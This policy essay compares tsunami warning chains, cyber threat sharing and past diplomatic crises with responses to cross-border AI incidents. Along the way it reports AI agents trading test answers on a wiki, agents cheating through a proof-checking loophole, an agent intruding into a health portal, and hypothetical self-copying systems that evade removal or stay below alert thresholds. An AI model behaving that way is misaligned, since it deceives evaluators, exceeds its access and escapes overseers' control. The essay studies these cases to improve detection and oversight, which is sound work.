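Until 2014, the Pacific centre assigned each country an alert level, such as "watch" or "warning". This caused confusion when a country's own experts had chosen a different level. On 1 October of that year, the centre stopped issuing warnings to foreign countries and sent them only forecasts. *National TWC SOPs* (Kong and McCreery, 2014) had informed national officials of the change in advance. The centre's messages now carry a notice that "national authorities will determine the appropriate level of alert for each country".

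This division of labour makes the system politically easy to join. Governments can receive messages without promising to act on them, and the centre does not have to know which roads flood or how many people are on the beach. But even a perfect forecast achieves nothing in a country where no one is ready to act on it.

Member states have therefore agreed that each will name a focal point staffed day and night. It must be an office or a post, because an individual might be on holiday. By contrast, OpenAI's email about the Australian Medicare portal went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

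Anyone can read the centre's text messages, but it sends the detailed maps only to the national contacts, because members feared that the public would misread the maps.

### December 2004: a bulletin with nobody to receive it

The system covered only the Pacific when an earthquake off Sumatra caused the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004, which killed about 228,000 people. The centre in Hawaii, run by the American agency NOAA, still detected the earthquake. The table adds the waves' approximate arrival times to the timeline that NOAA (2005) reconstructed from telephone records.

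| Time after the earthquake | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | The alarm sounds in Hawaii |
| 15 minutes | The centre's first bulletin reports no threat to Pacific coasts |
| About 20 minutes | The first wave reaches northern Sumatra |
| 65 minutes | A second bulletin raises the magnitude from about 8.0 to 8.5 and mentions a possible tsunami near the epicentre |
| About 90 minutes | The centre reaches Australia's emergency agency by telephone |
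| About 2 hours | Waves reach Sri Lanka and India |
| About 2.5 hours | Staff in Hawaii learn of deaths in Sri Lanka from news websites |
| About 7 hours | Waves reach Somalia |

The first bulletin was correct about the Pacific but useless to the countries in danger. India, Sri Lanka and the Maldives did not belong to the system, according to NOAA Magazine's *Updated Timeline*. The National Academies' *Extreme Waves* (2006) adds that they had no arrangements for warning their own people, even if the centre had reached them. The Indian Ocean also had too few gauges reporting in real time for the centre to confirm a tsunami.

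No warning system could have done much for the nearest towns in Sumatra, but the waves took two hours to reach Sri Lanka and seven to reach Somalia. In Kenya, where officials had heard the news and cleared beaches before the waves came, one person died.

Governments then built the tsunami warning system that the Indian Ocean had lacked. According to NOAA, Australia, India and Indonesia lead the system, and national centres receive its messages and issue warnings. The system took years to negotiate, but the first minutes of an emergency now require little diplomacy.

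### First estimates that were too low

On 11 March 2011, Japan's meteorological agency issued a tsunami warning three minutes after a great earthquake off the country's north-east coast. It forecast waves of six metres for Miyagi prefecture and three metres for Iwate and Fukushima. Twenty-eight minutes after the earthquake, when offshore buoys had measured the tsunami, the agency raised the forecast for Miyagi to more than ten metres, but by then the first large waves were minutes from land. Some people had heard "three metres" and trusted their sea walls, and power cuts prevented many others from receiving the correction. More than 18,000 people died or went missing.

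The agency had estimated the magnitude at 7.9, but it was 9.0. The largest earthquakes keep rupturing for several minutes, and quick methods, which rely on the early and rapid vibrations, cannot distinguish a magnitude of 8 from a 9. Each whole step in magnitude represents about 32 times as much energy, so a small error in magnitude leads to a large error in judging the danger.

| Earthquake | First estimate | Final magnitude | Energy compared with first estimate |
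|---|---|---|---|
| Sumatra, 2004 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 45 times |
| Japan, 2011 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 45 times |
| Kamchatka, 2025 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 16 times |

Since 2013, Japan has left wave heights out of its first tsunami warning when an earthquake off its coast might be larger than the quick methods can measure. The warning describes the expected tsunami only as "huge" or "high", and the agency adds heights once it has better data. An AI incident may also look small at first, because early reports cover only the victims who have noticed. A first AI alert might therefore do better to give a broad class of danger than a count of affected computers.

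The rules did not fit the causes of two later disasters. On 28 September 2018, a magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck near Palu, an Indonesian city at the end of a narrow bay. Indonesia's agency issued a warning after five minutes but expected waves of less than half a metre at Palu. The waves were several metres high, probably because of underwater landslides, and arrived within about ten minutes. The earthquake had knocked out power and telephones, so few people received the warning. The agency lifted the warning about half an hour after issuing it, partly because the nearest working gauge, some 200 kilometres away, had registered only six centimetres. The earthquake, landslides and tsunami together left more than 4,000 people dead or missing.

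On 15 January 2022, the volcano Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai exploded. The tsunami alert tables start with an earthquake's magnitude, but there was no large earthquake. The explosion also sent a pressure wave through the air that raised waves ahead of the ordinary tsunami, so the sea began to rise in Japan more than two hours earlier than forecasters expected. Japan's meteorological agency had announced that it expected no damage. It issued a warning 11 hours after the eruption, when a gauge had already measured a 1.2-metre tsunami. In Peru, where the authorities had issued no warning, two people drowned on a beach.

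Gauges salvaged part of the tsunami response in 2022 because they measure the sea itself, whatever has disturbed it. Like tsunami warnings, AI alerts need to measure both causes and effects. An alarm triggered by a known cause, such as an agent using a stolen password, is quick but misses anything new. An alarm triggered by an effect, such as failing payments, comes later but catches emergencies whose causes nobody had thought of.

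### What false alarms cost

On 30 July 2025, one of the largest earthquakes ever recorded struck off Kamchatka, in Russia's far east. Waves of several metres flooded the port of Severo-Kurilsk. Japan told about two million people to leave the coast, Chile moved about 1.4 million, and Hawaii evacuated too. Japan's meteorological agency had warned of waves of up to three metres, but the highest in the country was about 1.3 metres. No one is known to have drowned in the tsunami, but a woman in Japan died when her car went over a cliff as she drove to safety.

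The waves were real and exceeded the one-metre threshold, so whether this counts as a false alarm depends on the definition. If a warning is correct only when the waves do serious damage, about three-quarters of the warnings for Hawaii in the second half of the twentieth century were false. The UNESCO guide acknowledges that the older procedures were "extremely conservative" and that destructive waves never reached most places under a warning.

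False alarms are expensive. In November 2003, a deep-ocean sensor showed that a tsunami from Alaska was small, and forecasters cancelled their warning before Hawaii evacuated. NOAA estimated that this saved $68 million. If one warning in four is true, Hawaii would evacuate four times for each real wave, at a total cost of $272 million. Evacuating on every warning is then worthwhile if it prevents more than $272 million of harm when the wave is real, as it easily would if the wave would otherwise kill hundreds of people. For AI emergencies, nobody can yet say how much a false alarm would cost or what share of alerts would be true.

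Better sensors and models let officials cancel warnings early or evacuate fewer people. According to UCAR's *Tsunami Warning Center Reference Guide*, they should also make later warnings more credible.

A credible alarm is not enough if people don't know what to do when they hear it. Hilo, Hawaii, had recently changed its siren signals when a tsunami struck in May 1960. The sirens sounded hours before the largest wave, and nearly everyone heard them, but fewer than half of the people researchers later interviewed had left. The tsunami killed 61 people in the town.

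This is why the Pacific countries practise. They tested the centre's new messages in international exercises in 2011 and 2013, then ran old and new messages side by side for almost 18 months before switching. Drills matter most where waves arrive too quickly for alerts to be much use. If the waves are less than 30 to 45 minutes away, Kong and Wang want people to leave as soon as the ground shakes, without waiting for officials. On the Indonesian island of Simeulue, which the 2004 tsunami reached within minutes, people knew from a story about a wave in 1907 to run uphill after an earthquake, and all but seven of about 78,000 survived.

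The staff also need practice. Kong and Wang advise countries that fill in their messages automatically to review them before sending them. Their own sample message contains an error that a review could catch, giving the earthquake a magnitude of 8.2 in one section and 9.0 in another.

### The American exchange of cyber threat data

The closest digital counterpart is Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that America's cybersecurity agency, CISA, opened in 2016. An *indicator* is a technical trace of an attack, such as the internet address that controls a piece of malware. When one member's computers send in an indicator, the service passes it to the others in a standard format, and their firewalls can block the address without anyone reading a message. Members include federal agencies, American companies, and some foreign governments and companies.

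The service has had trouble keeping both members and data. These figures come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at DHS, CISA's parent department.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
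| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Two members account for most of the swings in volume. In 2022, a federal agency that had supplied about nine million indicators stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns, according to The Record. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one cybersecurity company, which joined that March and supplied 89 per cent of the collection open to all members, so the volume would collapse again if it left. The inspectors blamed the loss of members partly on CISA, which had made too little effort to recruit and keep them.

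The number of alerts is a poor measure of their value. An earlier audit covering 2019 and 2020 found that the data were not always good enough to identify and stop a threat, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. An internet address shared without explanation may belong to an attacker or to a harmless server that the attacker used for a day. CISA similarly concluded that members need enough context to know which alerts to act on first. The private members who answered the inspectors' latest questions found the service useful, but only ten of 135 answered.

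The law behind the exchange is also unstable. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share threat data. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Further short extensions followed. The latest moves the expiry date to 11 December 2026, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that a longer renewal is stuck in the Senate because Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants it to include a provision on free speech. Even if the law lapses, CISA has no immediate plan to close the service, which costs about $1 million a month.

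*Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked Congress in November to renew the law for ten years. They argued that AI finds and exploits weaknesses so quickly that defenders can keep up only by sharing information faster, and that companies will not share without legal certainty. The first claim is hard to dispute. But the number of participants fell from 304 to 88 between 2020 and 2023, while the law was fully in force, so legal protection alone is not enough to sustain an exchange.

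### Building the same chain for AI

| Link | Tsunami | AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Seismometers and sea-level gauges | Agents' logs, cloud records and victims' networks |
| Owner | Public bodies in many countries | Mostly the company whose system is at fault |
| Threshold | Magnitude, depth and distance | None agreed |
| Recipient | A staffed office in each country | Varies, and often nobody |
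| Action | Move people uphill | Cut off the agents, or block them |

The developer's log is the best sensor, but outsiders can sometimes piece together what agents have done. After Reuters reported in September 2026 that thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, had used a wiki to trade answers on a timed test, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller had his own AI agent search the web for the odd names and phrases those agents had used. He was sharing more sites within hours. The volunteers he works with have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

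Their search began only after a news report, but permanent sensors are possible. Palisade Research has run decoy servers that look easy to break into and contain hidden instructions that only a language model would follow. A visitor that obeys within a second or two is probably an AI agent. Such decoys would be the closest equivalent to a seismometer because they work without the developer's cooperation. They catch only agents that attack at random, so they would have missed the one that went straight to the Medicare portal.

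A threshold for AI cannot be a single number like an earthquake's magnitude, because seismologists have a century of records relating magnitudes to waves and no such records exist for agents. The first alerts could rely on a few events that outsiders can observe, such as agents with the same traits entering networks in two countries within a day. They could also cover a developer's failure to shut down its own system, which only the developer can report and which is already an immediate trigger in the Arcadia Impact criteria.

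A fast alert helps only if the last two links are also fast. In the invented payments case, suppose that clearing houses in B, C and D automatically send counts of failed requests to a shared centre. By 02:50 on Tuesday, its staff see that all the failures come from one data centre in A, and they alert A. Reaching this point takes 50 minutes instead of 14 hours. If A and the others then need the usual 30 hours to consult, decide and act, the agents stop at 08:50 on Wednesday, almost 13 hours after the missed settlement. If A has a duty officer who can check the alert in an hour and have the agents cut off in another two, they stop at 05:50 on Tuesday.

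The tsunami division of labour only partly works in this example. Sri Lanka can save its people from a tsunami by moving them, whatever Indonesia does. B can block some of the agents' accounts, but only A can stop the agents. An AI alert therefore has to reach both the countries at risk and the country that hosts the system. The countries at risk can decide for themselves how to respond, as they do in the Pacific, but the host country would need to have promised beforehand what it will do.

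Existing arrangements each supply part of this chain. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses with one another, but not with governments. The planned channel between Washington and Beijing will connect only those two governments and has no published threshold. Public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on news reports, so they record incidents but do not issue alerts.

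### An earthquake has no owner

No one loses customers by reporting an earthquake, and a government could not hide one because stations in other countries would register it within minutes. By contrast, an AI company that reports an incident may face lawsuits, new rules and a fall in its share price, and it often controls the only good evidence. OpenAI confirmed the incident with the wiki only after Reuters reported it.

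The American cyber exchange offers two partial remedies, protection from lawsuits and anonymity. A company that sends indicators to CISA can withhold its name from other federal agencies. Anonymity would work less well for AI, because only a handful of companies make the most advanced models and others could guess which one had sent the report. A government that wants the agents stopped also has to know whom to ask.

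Independent sensors would give a company more reason to report an incident. If decoy servers, cloud providers and victims are likely to reveal it within days, the company gains little by staying silent and can at least get credit for speaking first. This suggests building these sensors early, although each would provide less information than the developer has.

The Pacific centre can also publish its thresholds because earthquakes do not adapt to them, whereas an attacker or a capable AI system could read a threshold and stay below it. Technical traces go out of date too. Wiedermann-Möller found new sites because the agents kept reusing the same names, which they could easily have changed, and the espionage group that Anthropic described in 2026 had agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product recognised it. Alerts that describe behaviour, such as agents leaving messages for one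 another on a public website, should stay useful longer than alerts that list names and addresses. The Pacific practice of publishing a short text and sending the details to named offices would also suit AI, though the purpose would be to prevent evasion rather than confusion.

### Agents that report other agents

People have been able to report misbehaving AI on a website since at least July 2026 (Knight, *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, 2026). *Got a rogue AI?* (Euronews, 2026) reports that two hotlines opened in September for AI agents themselves to report misconduct. The idea is that an agent working beside others may see misconduct weeks before a human reads the logs.

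Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built one of the hotlines for agents that can only read web pages. An agent sends a report by writing it into a page's address and requesting that page, and the hotline's server keeps the address. The agents on the wiki had posted their messages with the same kind of request. The second hotline is for agents with full internet access, which can file a report with a single typed command and choose whether to make it public. It also accepts reports from people. These details come from a Ukrainian news article, *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного* (Сизов, 2026).

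Some evidence suggests that agents would use a hotline. The same article describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematical problems. After one found a loophole in the checking, cheating spread, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" 34 extremely hard problems. Some agents examined the false proofs, warned others and complained to the organisers. When they got no support, they complained through a tool meant for reporting software faults. In the end, 24 agents were reporting and 14 were cheating, which suggests that most of the 100 did neither.

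An experiment with mathematical problems is weak evidence of what agents would do in a real attack, where all of them might be copies of one model with the same blind spot. The agents' reports may also be poor. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails from AI agents and called them "vaguely coherent". Since real emergencies are rare, even careful agents would produce mostly false alarms, and a hostile agent could flood the hotline with reports or accuse an innocent agent. A report might also contain a company's secrets, which gives developers a reason to block the hotlines.

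Both hotlines are open at all hours, which many governments cannot offer. But a researcher who receives a credible report at night cannot stop an agent and has no agreed list of people to call who can. A report from an agent would be most useful as a first warning, like the seismic alarm that brings the duty staff in Hawaii to their desks. Whoever receives the report would then check it against the developer's logs before alerting anyone abroad.

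## What diplomacy still contributes after a fast incident

Even an alert that arrives within minutes may come too late to stop the first harm. The third premise of the argument against diplomacy, that a process ending after the harm cannot change the outcome, is true of any single harm, such as the missed settlement in the invented payments case. But a crisis also includes possible retaliation, repairs, the risk that the same fault recurs and the lack of rules for the next case. In the payments case, each of these problems had its own response window, and most were still open when the agents stopped.

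It is harder to show that diplomacy changes these later events. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, points out that governments keep most crisis calls secret and that nobody can see what would have happened without them. Two clues are whether governments changed their behaviour soon after they talked and whether they had other reasons to act as they did.

### The first hours after the missile in Przewodów

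At about 3:40 p.m. on 15 November 2022, during a heavy Russian bombardment of Ukraine, a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village six kilometres from the border. Poland belongs to NATO, so a Russian attack could have drawn in the whole alliance. Ukrainian leaders immediately blamed Russia, and so did Latvia's defence minister. The Associated Press quoted an unnamed American intelligence official saying the same, but later corrected its story.

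Poland put its forces on high alert and summoned the Russian ambassador, but it would not accuse anyone without evidence, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *NATO Demonstrates Renewed Cohesion in Resolute Response to Missile Strike*. Poland's foreign ministry called the missile "Russian-made", which left open who had fired it, since Ukraine also uses Soviet-designed missiles.

American officials had early signs that the missile was Ukrainian. The Business Standard's *How the Biden White House scrambled after Poland missile blast* reports that while they checked, the deputy secretary of state, Wendy Sherman, asked foreign diplomats to be "measured". President Biden, who was at a summit in Bali, gathered the G7 leaders at 9 a.m. and told them what the United States had learned. It was 2 a.m. in Poland, a little over ten hours after the explosion.

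Diplomacy probably did not prevent a war that night. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, told reporters the next day that the missile had lacked the "characteristics of an attack" that the alliance's air defences look for (NATO transcript). The military therefore had grounds for restraint before any ambassador spoke. Even if the missile had been Russian, the allies would have had a choice, because the mutual defence clause does not start a war automatically, as Responsible Statecraft's *Deep breaths* (2022) argues.

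The talks had a clearer effect on what governments claimed. President Zelensky first blamed Russia and then insisted that the missile was not Ukrainian. After Poland agreed to let Ukrainian investigators join its inquiry, he said that he did not know for certain whose it was. OSW's *Deficiencies of Ukraine's air defence. 267th day of the war* (2022) attributes the change to information from Poland and the United States. The Hungarian Conservative's *Poland's Ex-President Duda Exposes How Ukraine Tries to Pull Allies into War* reports that Andrzej Duda, Poland's president at the time, later claimed Zelensky had pressed him to blame Russia. The magazine is partisan and Duda was defending his own record, but if he is right, Poland had to resist pressure from Ukraine as well as suspicion of Russia.

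The direct line to Moscow contributed nothing, because the top American general, Mark Milley, tried to reach his Russian counterpart and failed. *Russia didn't take US phone call after Poland missile strike* (Copp and Baldor, 2022) reports that several defence officials described this as not unusual. The allies settled the facts among themselves, and Moscow could read the result in their public statements. A Kremlin spokesman called the American reaction "restrained".

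CEPA's *NATO Next Time a Missile Hits Poland* calls many aspects of NATO's first response a textbook case, but notes that there was ample time to check the facts because there had been only one explosion. A sustained assault would have been different. Runaway AI agents are more like a sustained assault, since they keep doing damage while officials look for the cause. An automatic halt would remove that time pressure, so a government could wait until morning to decide whether it had been attacked.

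### Eleven days to agree on a letter

On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles off China's Hainan island. The fighter crashed, killing its pilot, Wang Wei. The EP-3 fell thousands of feet before its crew regained control and landed without permission at a Chinese naval airfield. China detained the 24 Americans on board. This timeline uses the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) and ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), which contains the recollections of Darryl Johnson, a State Department official who handled the crisis.

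| Date in 2001 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 April, 9:07 a.m. in Beijing | The aircraft collide |
| 1 April, 7 p.m. | China's foreign ministry receives the American ambassador |
| 3 April, about midnight | An American officer first sees the crew |
| 4 April | President Jiang Zemin calls for an apology and leaves for Latin America; Colin Powell, the secretary of state, expresses regret |
| 6 April | The two sides are exchanging drafts of a letter |
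| 11 April | The ambassador delivers the final letter |
| 12 April | The crew leaves China |
| 3 July | The last large section of the plane leaves China |

The ambassador, Joseph Prueher, had asked for a meeting as soon as he heard of the collision, but it was a Sunday morning and most senior leaders were out of town planting trees. When officials met with him, they said the American plane had run into the fighter. Prueher, a former naval aviator, replied that a slower aircraft cannot overtake a faster one. Neither side persuaded the other. CPTV's *25 Years Ago Today, a Mid-Air Collision Sparked an 11-Day U.S.-China Standoff* (2026) notes that the two countries still tell very different stories.

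China wanted an apology, but the United States thought its crew had done nothing wrong. Powell had insisted from the beginning on calling the collision an "accident", which avoided accusing China of trying to bring down the plane. The two governments agreed on a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and "very sorry" that the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. Beijing could treat this as an apology while Washington denied that it was one.

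The letter probably determined when the crew went home and on what terms. China had publicly demanded an apology, and it released the crew a day after accepting the letter as a substitute. Stratfor's *Over the South China Sea, Increasingly Close Encounters* (2001) predicted on the second day that the two governments would probably avoid a crisis and seek a diplomatic solution. This suggests that war was unlikely, but it doesn't show that the crew would have gone home without diplomacy, because the forecast relied on diplomacy.

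The negotiations could have gone faster. Johnson remembers the process having "virtually stopped" when Jiang left on a trip, because China's leaders had delegated so little, and restarting when he came home around 9 April. The Congressional Research Service wrote in the year of the collision that Jiang's trip lasted 13 days and that the two sides exchanged drafts during it, so Johnson's dates are probably wrong. His point about delegation may still hold, because the foreign ministry promised access to the crew on the second day but the navy kept American officials waiting until late on the third.

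Governments could draft some of what they would say about an AI accident before one happens. A first statement might say that a system in country A has caused harm in country B, that A regrets it and is investigating, and that neither government takes the statement as an admission of fault. If a duty officer already had permission to send it, B would not have to interpret a day of silence, as Pakistan did after India's accidental missile launch.

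### Naming a culprit after NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, attackers used an update to Ukrainian accounting software to release NotPetya, a program that looked like ransomware but was built mainly to disrupt. It spread from Ukraine to companies around the world within hours and crippled the shipping firm Maersk. Craig Williams of Cisco's security division said, "By the second you saw it, your data center was already gone" (quoted in InsideHook). A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion, as former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed to Wired (quoted in Xanni 2018).

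Ukraine's security service publicly accused Russia of the NotPetya attack within days, but Britain and the United States took 233 days to do the same. Britain blamed the Russian military on 15 February 2018, after its cyber centre found the military "almost certainly" responsible (UK Foreign Office, *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*). The White House blamed Russia the same day and promised "international consequences" (Sobczak, *White House pins 'reckless' cyberattack on Russia*, 2018). American sanctions followed in March 2018 and European ones in July 2020. In October 2020, an American grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, but all six lived in Russia, beyond the reach of an American court. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1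 billion.

Some doubt that any of this deters attackers. OODA Loop's *Hacking Blame Games Don't Work. Will Anything?* (2024) quotes the cyber policy expert James Lewis as saying that attackers "know you're not going to do anything". Experts cited in Help Net Security's *Sanctions won't stop cyberattacks, but they can still "bite"* think that late sanctions become largely symbolic, which would apply to sanctions imposed after three years.

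One reply is that penalties make attacks harder to carry out even if they don't stop them. Friedman (2026), in *The US Playbook for Digital Warfare*, argues that sanctions and prosecutions deter attacks cumulatively, by exposing attackers and constraining the networks that serve them. Infosecurity Magazine reports in *Nation-State Cyber Ecosystems Weakened by Sanctions, Report Reveals* that a study by the British defence institute RUSI found that sanctions had weakened state hacking networks, although the effect of the European Union's sanctions was unclear. The other reply is that repeated accusations slowly establish what governments regard as unacceptable. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* (2025) bases this argument on the accusations that followed Iran's 2022 cyberattack on Albania, but suggests only that such accusations may have this effect over time.

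NotPetya doesn't show whether public accusations deter attacks. Russia has not released anything as costly since, but it had its own reason for caution, because the program also hit Russian businesses. Russian attacks also continued to spill across borders after the accusations. In February 2022, as it invaded Ukraine, Russia disabled part of the Viasat satellite network, which cut the remote connection to thousands of German wind turbines. Western governments blamed Russia after 75 days, less than a third of the time they had taken to blame it for NotPetya.

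Accusations also have a purpose besides deterrence. The Stimson Center's *Attribution and Responsive Action* summarises a discussion in which participants thought that accusations had an unclear and possibly weakening effect on attackers, but valued them for showing victims and the public that somebody was being held to account.

Penalties may work better after an AI accident than after a covert attack by a state. OpenAI identified its own agent as the intruder in the Australian Medicare portal, so nobody had to spend months finding the culprit. A company with offices and customers abroad is also easier to fine than a military officer in Moscow. But companies will have less reason to report incidents honestly if every report leads to a fine, so the penalty for hiding an incident should be much heavier than the penalty for causing one.

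### Stopping a system that runs in several countries

One government or company can stop agents that run in a single data centre. But suppose a runaway system has put copies of itself on rented servers in ten countries, and any surviving copy can start the spread again. If each government has a 95 per cent chance of finding every copy on its territory, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If nine governments improve to 99 per cent but the tenth has only a 50 per cent chance, the overall chance falls to 46 per cent. Further effort at home would barely help the nine. They would gain far more by sending engineers and detection tools to the tenth country, which they can do only if its government lets them in.

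The governments would also have to agree on an hour to remove their copies of the system, and keep that hour secret beforehand. If country A removes its copies on Monday and country B waits until Wednesday, the system can return from B to A on Tuesday.

In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a large criminal network of infected computers, in one coordinated operation. They then used the servers to send victims' machines an update that removed the program in April. Criminals rebuilt Emotet, and it reappeared in November. The operation shows that countries can act together against software that has spread across borders, but also that removal may be temporary. An AI system that is hiding could be even harder to remove, because it might notice the preparations.

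Ruhl imagines China learning that an advanced system from a laboratory in a third country is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. In that scenario, Beijing and Washington may have only minutes to act together. They could not plan anything like the Emotet operation that quickly. At most, they could warn each other and carry out halts they had already prepared. The joint search for surviving copies would come afterwards and could take months.

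### Evidence that is also a secret

The damaged EP-3 was evidence of how the collision had happened, but it was also full of secret equipment. Its crew smashed as much of the equipment as they could before landing. The United States said China had no right to board the plane, while China claimed a right to inspect it.

A captured copy of an AI model would cause the same dispute. B's investigators would want to run it to find out whether it had malfunctioned or was following orders. The company in A would see them taking weights that had cost it billions to produce. If the two governments first discussed this after the incident, each would suspect the other's motives.

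They could agree beforehand to handle the evidence in stages. First, B would keep the copy offline and sealed. Then each side would hand over only the records that concerned the other. B would share the traffic that reached its networks, and A would share the log of what the agents did there. If the records disagreed, engineers from both countries would test the sealed copy together. Poland's decision to admit Ukrainian investigators is a modest precedent, because it meant Ukraine no longer had to accept or reject a summary written by others. A joint inquiry works less well when one participant has a secret to protect, so the first two stages would have to answer most questions.

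### Restarting, paying and changing the rules

In May 2001 the United States resumed surveillance flights near China while its EP-3 plane was still on Hainan. China then refused to let the plane fly home, although American engineers thought they could repair it. Workers had to cut it up and send it back on a Russian cargo aircraft, under a contract worth up to $5.8 million. The United States had the right to resume the flights under international law, but by doing so before settling the rest of the dispute, it may have lost the cheaper option of flying the plane home.

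Countries face the same choice when an AI service has been halted. In the invented case, A might let the agents resume on Friday, once the company had restored the earlier version. If C still suspected an attack, it could block every payment from A, which would harm firms that had nothing to do with the agents. A would do better to send the test results first and let each country readmit the agents when its own banks were satisfied. C could then keep the agents out for another week without quarrelling with B, which might want them back at once.

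The two countries also failed to agree on compensation, and they had no agreed list of which costs counted. China billed the United States about $1 million for costs that included detaining the crew. The United States offered $34,567, about 3 per cent of the bill, and called the sum non-negotiable. China rejected the offer.

Governments have done better when they agreed on liability in advance. In January 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Kosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. A 1972 treaty made the launching state liable for damage on the ground whether or not it was at fault. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up, and in 1981, during the Cold War, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. A comparable rule for AI could require the country that hosts a runaway system to pay foreign victims first and recover the money from the company later.

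Victims might otherwise depend on insurance, and an insurer can refuse to pay if a government is blamed for the incident. The food company Mondelez claimed about $100 million for damage from NotPetya, and its insurer, Zurich, refused to pay because the policy excluded hostile or warlike acts by governments. The two settled in 2022. A bank in B could face the same refusal if officials in C announced too early that the agents were a weapon.

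The last task is to change the rules that failed. A joint review might show that each country's losses stayed below a trigger that their combined losses would have exceeded. Godek and Elmgren would have their proposed U.S.-China dialogue conduct such reviews regularly. Without a regular forum, revision can take many years. In April 2001 China declined to use the existing maritime safety agreement as the basis for talks about the collision, and the two militaries did not adopt detailed rules for encounters in the air until 2015.

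### What later diplomacy cannot repair

All these functions depend on people being able to regain control. If an AI system escaped permanently and could defeat every attempt to contain it, there would be no restart to negotiate and perhaps nobody able to pay or collect compensation. The third premise is right about such a case. Diplomacy could matter only beforehand, through agreements on safeguards, or during any short period in which the system still depended on machines that people could switch off. Less extreme incidents can also cause permanent losses, since no agreement can make stolen model weights secret again or bring back people who died when a hospital lost power.

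Talking can also make a crisis worse. Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* describes how Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin used the hotline during the 1967 Six-Day War to warn President Johnson of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. In 1971 Henry Kissinger used the line to put pressure on Moscow over the war between India and Pakistan. A government could likewise use an AI incident channel to threaten, or to lie about an attack it had ordered. Miller still thinks a hotline is worthwhile as insurance, but that its usefulness depends on what leaders choose to send.

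### Why anyone would believe the first message

A message such as "our agents have malfunctioned" is useful only if the receiver believes it. Suppose C thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A has attacked it. An innocent government would send that message 95 per cent of the time, but an attacker would send it almost as often, say 90 per cent of the time, because lying costs little. By Bayes' rule, the message lowers C's estimate of an attack only to

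0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95) ≈ 49 per cent

Now suppose that A and C have exchanged reports on minor incidents for two years, in an agreed format that includes records C can compare with its own network data. An attacker would find it much harder to send a false report that passed this check. If it succeeded only 10 per cent of the time, the same message would lower C's estimate to about 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how earlier contact can make a telephone line more useful by helping the receiver tell an honest message from a false one.

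Personal acquaintance can serve some of the same purposes. In 2020, American officials learned that China's military feared a surprise attack. Milley reportedly called his Chinese counterpart, whom he had known for about five years, and said, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." The Chinese general could not verify the promise, so he had to rely on his judgment of Milley. Ruhl cites the call as a case where a hotline seems to have eased tension.

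Lower-level officials can also keep talking when their leaders refuse to speak to each other. During the 2001 standoff, Johnson met He Yafei, the deputy head of the Chinese embassy, whom he knew well, and they agreed to leave their notetakers outside. The conversation was heated, and Johnson does not claim that it produced the letter, but it let him explain that each day beyond the first week would damage relations. Engineers and mid-level officials who deal with AI incidents could keep similar contacts, which would attract less attention than a call between presidents and be easier to continue during a quarrel.

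Agreements, hotlines and personal contacts do not guarantee an answer. China and the United States had a maritime safety agreement, a presidential hotline and diplomats who knew one another in 2001, and Prueher still waited about ten hours for his first meeting. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. The planned channel for AI incidents could help build that habit if the two governments used it for minor incidents from the start. An official who received the first serious message would then know how often earlier messages had proved true.
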